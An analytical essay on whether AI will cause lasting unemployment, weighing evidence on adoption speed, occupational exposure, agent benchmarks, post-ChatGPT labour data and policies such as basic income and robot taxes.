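Displaced workers, or at least their children, found other work after earlier waves of mechanization. People who think this time is different may mean that AI is spreading faster than workers can retrain, that it is reaching almost every occupation at once, or that it will be able to do the new jobs too. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and each needs different evidence.

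We don't know how Rallo would answer any of them or whether his view has changed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the optimistic answers here come from other people.

### Faster than people can retrain

If working lives last 40 years, about 2.5% of the people in an occupation retire each year. An occupation of 100 people can therefore shrink to 88 in five years without dismissals if employers hire nobody. This hurts the young people who would have taken those twelve jobs. If AI cuts the same occupation to 50 in five years, another 38 people have to leave in mid-career.

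Electricity took decades to spread. The economic historian Paul David noted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied only about half of American factories' mechanical power by 1920, nearly forty years after the first power stations opened. Owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit. An office that wants to use a chatbot already has the computers and can subscribe for a few tens of euros a month.

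The economist interviewed in *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss* (Rodriguez, 2023) takes this difference seriously. The low cost and wide range of uses of language models suggest that they could affect the economy faster than earlier technologies did. But regulation, lobbying by threatened professions, resistance to change and companies' fear of risk could slow that effect. This is awkward for free-market economists, because some of these obstacles would give workers time to retrain but are also barriers to competition that such economists usually want to remove.

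Wolfgang Münchau (2026), a commentator on the European economy, accepts in *Lo que la IA puede y no puede hacer* that AI is already replacing some office tasks, but calls many forecasts of immediate mass replacement exaggerated. He expects gradual, uneven effects that depend on how companies and countries adopt AI, leaving time to adjust. The failure of past forecasts gives his view some support. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Mounk and Garicano discuss why Silicon Valley's predictions about automation keep turning out wrong. A well-known example is Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, who were still in demand a decade later.

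Slow adoption helps only if people use the time to learn something else. Andrés expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, but he largely concedes the point about retraining when he warns that almost nobody is prepared for the new jobs.

### Almost every occupation at once

Farm workers' children could go into factories, and factory workers' children into offices, because machines had not yet taken over much of the work there. AI may now take over the office jobs that displaced workers would usually move into. Dans (2023), in *De los algoritmos a los robots*, recalls that most people expected robots to take the dull, dirty and dangerous jobs first, whereas generative AI seems to have started with administrative and creative ones. Office workers who lose their jobs may then have to look for work in care, construction or repairs. Those fields need people, but a large influx would hold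 down pay.

Estimates of how many jobs AI will affect are easy to misread. *Seamos optimistas* (Sevilla, 2026) cites an estimate that AI and robots will affect about 300 million jobs, wholly or partly, and that some 40 professions may disappear. The first number matches a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast, which counted the equivalent of full-time jobs. Under that method, four jobs in which AI can do a quarter of the tasks count as one exposed job, although all four people still have work that AI can't do.

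The International Labour Organization's estimates of how many jobs are exposed to generative AI depend heavily on how exposure is defined. According to RankiaPro's *Inteligencia artificial, mercado laboral y paradoja de Jevons* (2026), the organisation puts the share at 24% worldwide and a third in rich countries. When it accounts for the variety of tasks within each job, the share falls to little more than 3% worldwide and about twice that in rich countries. Even the higher figures are far below "almost every occupation", but they reflect what AI could do when the organisation made the estimate, and AI has improved quickly.

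A job can also disappear before AI can do all of it. El Español's *¿Por qué la IA no ha destruido aún miles de puestos* (2026) notes that there is still no job in which AI systematically handles every task. But if AI does 80% of the work of five clerks, the remaining 20% is enough work for one full-time clerk. Unless customers want more of what the clerks produce, the employer needs only one.

### The new jobs too

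Daniel Susskind expects large job losses in the long run. In *A World Without Work* (2020), he accepts that machines make the economy richer and so create demand for more work. But he points out that economists who stop there assume people will do that work. He calls this the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". He thinks machines will do more of the extra work as they become capable of more tasks.

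He expects the change to come in two stages. At first there are enough jobs, but people can't take them because they lack the skills, live in the wrong place or don't want that kind of work. Later there are too few jobs, whatever skills people have. Retraining helps in the first stage but can't solve the shortage of jobs in the second.

Optimists often reply that pessimists lack imagination. Lacalle says fifty-year forecasts always suffer from "presentism", or projecting the current situation forward. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that the only future jobs will be today's jobs that AI can't do. But it also applies to the assumption that people will remain better than machines at enough of the things customers want, since that projects the past forward too.

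Münchau is optimistic for a more specific reason, which is that he thinks AI lacks genuine creativity and cannot formulate original questions. Recent AI results in research mathematics make the claim about creativity hard to defend. Even if he is right about original questions, that limit would protect few workers, because few people earn their living by asking them.

If AI could do everything, what happened to wages would depend on the price of machine time. Whether AI is getting close to that point is a separate question, which depends on what it can do now.

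### Paid projects done by AI

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, is one of the more realistic tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps. It collects 240 freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as design, architecture, video, game development and data analysis. A typical project had taken a freelancer about 11 hours, but a few long ones raised the average to 29. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

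The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This increase over thirteen months supports the claim about speed better than any forecast does.

The 41% result applies to self-contained digital projects with a written brief, so it doesn't show that AI can do 41% of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and most jobs include a lot of both. The test also didn't measure whether clients choose to use the agents or buy more when projects become cheaper.

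Failures also take up time if nobody can predict which projects AI will fail. Suppose an agency has 100 projects that would each take a person 29 hours, for a total of 2,900 hours. It gives every project to AI first, spends an hour checking each result and redoes the failures by hand. With a success rate of 2.5%, the agency needs about 2,930 hours, about 30 more than without AI. At 41%, it needs 1,811 hours, a saving of 38%. If those successes are mainly on short projects that would take a person ten hours each, the saving falls to about 11%.

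On these assumptions, the agency had no reason to employ fewer people when using the agents of late 2025, but may have a reason to do so with those of late 2026. Employment data from before 2026 therefore mostly show the effects of chatbots that helped people with parts of their work, and are weak evidence about the effects of agents that can finish whole projects.

### Jobs since ChatGPT

In 2023 Dans was certain that technology would create unemployment, but his later columns have a different emphasis. In *Cuando el futuro del trabajo se repite*, Dans (2025) remarks that processes change but people remain at the centre. In *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo*, Dans (2026) compares AI to a tide that quietly changes companies' processes, organisation charts and hiring habits. He may still expect unemployment, but a slow change in hiring is closer to what researchers have found so far.

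The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6% to 9%. They also compared exposed and less exposed occupations within the same firms, so that a bad year for one company would not distort the result. The paper's November 2025 version put the relative fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations at 16%, up from 13% in the first version that August. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

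Payroll records cover enough people to reveal changes in a small group that most surveys would miss. But they don't prove that AI was the cause. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, which could also explain the result. The result holds when the three economists leave out technology firms, which weakens that explanation, but higher interest rates could still have made companies in other industries cut junior programmers before junior nurses. The records also don't show whether someone who was not hired as a programmer found equally good work at a firm that doesn't use ADP.

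In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including programmers, accountants and journalists, in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records. Workers whose employers encouraged chatbots fared no differently from the others, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 1% on pay or hours. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week.

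This is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect in 2023 and 2024 on people who already had jobs. It is weaker evidence about graduates looking for their first job, the group that worries Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, and it predates the AI agents of 2026, so it cannot show their effects.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studies the whole American labour market. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues measured how much the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release. Their index adds up the size of each rise or fall in an occupation's share of employment, then halves the total. If office work falls from 50% to 45% of jobs and care work rises from 20% to 25%, with no other changes, the index is 5%. By this measure, the mix had changed only about one percentage point more than at the same stage of the internet's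 spread, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

Such an index would detect a broad upheaval but could easily miss what the payroll records show. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers and 16% of them move to other occupations, the index rises by only 0.3 points. It also misses changes within an occupation, such as when an accountant keeps the title but does different work. The findings from Yale and ADP are therefore compatible.

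Evidence from 2026 has not settled the matter. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, which sells AI, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers. But they also found that young people were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, though the result was barely statistically significant. In July, the economist Jed Kolko discussed on EconoFact's podcast *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026) why AI had still changed employment so much less than share prices, investment and electricity demand.

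RankiaPro cites a larger-sounding result from the International Monetary Fund, which found that employment in some highly exposed occupations was 3.6% lower after five years in regions with high demand for AI skills. ChatGPT was little more than three years old at the start of 2026, so part of those five years came before its release. These regions also tend to differ from others in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

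Spain's unemployment rate fell below 10% for the first time since 2008, according to the national labour force survey published in January 2026. This rules out a collapse in employment by the end of 2025, but tourism, immigration and economic growth also affect total employment. If AI had kept Spanish firms from hiring 50,000 graduates, the loss would have been about 0.2% of the country's 22 million jobs, which is less than employment often changes from season to season.

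### Labour law, basic income and robot taxes

The free-market view most directly supports making it easier for firms to hire and for workers to change jobs. Bureaucracies employ people, so Lacalle is wrong to separate the two when he says, in *92 millones de empleos destruidos ¿culpa de la IA?*, that AI destroys bureaucracy rather than jobs. But if firms expect dismissals to be slow and costly, they may hesitate to create the new jobs that displaced workers need.

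The policy may also require public spending, as in Denmark, where employers can dismiss staff fairly easily but the state spends heavily on retraining and unemployment benefits. A free-market economist can approve of the easy dismissals and dislike the spending. Without that support, though, a displaced worker may have to take the first job available instead of training for a better one.

Rallo's position is clear on only one of the policies discussed here, basic income, but his book against it appeared seven years before ChatGPT. AI could weaken an objection based on job creation, because discouraging people from working would do little harm to the economy if machines did most of the work. AI would not affect an objection based on the injustice of taxing some people to pay others.

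*Sobre algunas críticas a la renta básica incondicional* (2017), a reply to critics by supporters of a basic income, argues that everyone below the richest fifth of the population would gain under their plan. Supporters also argue that a basic income increases liberty because someone who depends on an employer to survive isn't really free. Rallo's side sees the taxes that pay for it as the greater threat to liberty, and evidence about AI can't resolve that disagreement.

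A basic income can encourage some people to work and discourage others. Suppose everyone receives €600 a month and pays 45% tax on all earnings. Someone who takes a part-time job at €500 a month is €275 better off, but would gain nothing under an ordinary €600 benefit that the state reduces by one euro for every euro earned. Someone earning €3,000, however, keeps only 55 cents of each extra euro under the basic income and may decide to work less.

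Paying for a basic income is the harder problem if wages fall. Fuenmayor (2025), an economist at the University of Valencia, notes that employees' income made up 49% of Spain's disposable national income in 2023, and that the welfare state depends on taxes and contributions from that income. Instituto Santalucía's *Pensiones y robotización del trabajo* (2024) concludes that Spain is very far from being able to use a basic income as its main form of redistribution, and that the payment would not meet every need. If AI made a basic income necessary, most of the money would have to come from the owners of machines.

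Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has said that governments should tax companies' use of robots (Delaney, 2017, *Bill Gates*). He reasoned that a worker pays income tax, so a robot that takes over the same work should be taxed at a similar level (Bruegel, 2017, *Taxing robots?*). Gates has recently revived the debate, this time with generative AI in mind (Pérez-Barco, 2026, *¿Llegará la IA a pagar impuestos?*). Rallo's view of taxing robots or AI is unknown.

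Free-market critics usually object that a robot tax penalises the investment that makes a country richer, and that nobody can say what counts as a robot. For example, if a program lets ten accountants do the work of eleven, it is unclear whether it has replaced anyone. Dans (2026), in *Cae mal la inteligencia artificial*, also opposes stopping the technology, but he wants governments to regulate it and give it explicit social aims, which goes well beyond removing obstacles to hiring.

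The current tax system may already favour machines. A Spanish employer who pays a salary of €24,000 also pays social contributions of roughly 30%, so the worker costs about €31,200. A machine that does the same work for €28,000 saves the firm €3,200, but if neither were taxed, the machine would cost €4,000 more than the worker. A free-market economist could propose removing this bias by cutting taxes on employment, though governments would then have to fund pensions another way.

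In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles make a limited case for a robot tax. In their model, a government should tax robots until the workers who are too old to change occupation retire. By then, younger people have chosen occupations that robots can't do. The case for ending the tax therefore depends on such occupations continuing to exist, which Susskind doubts.
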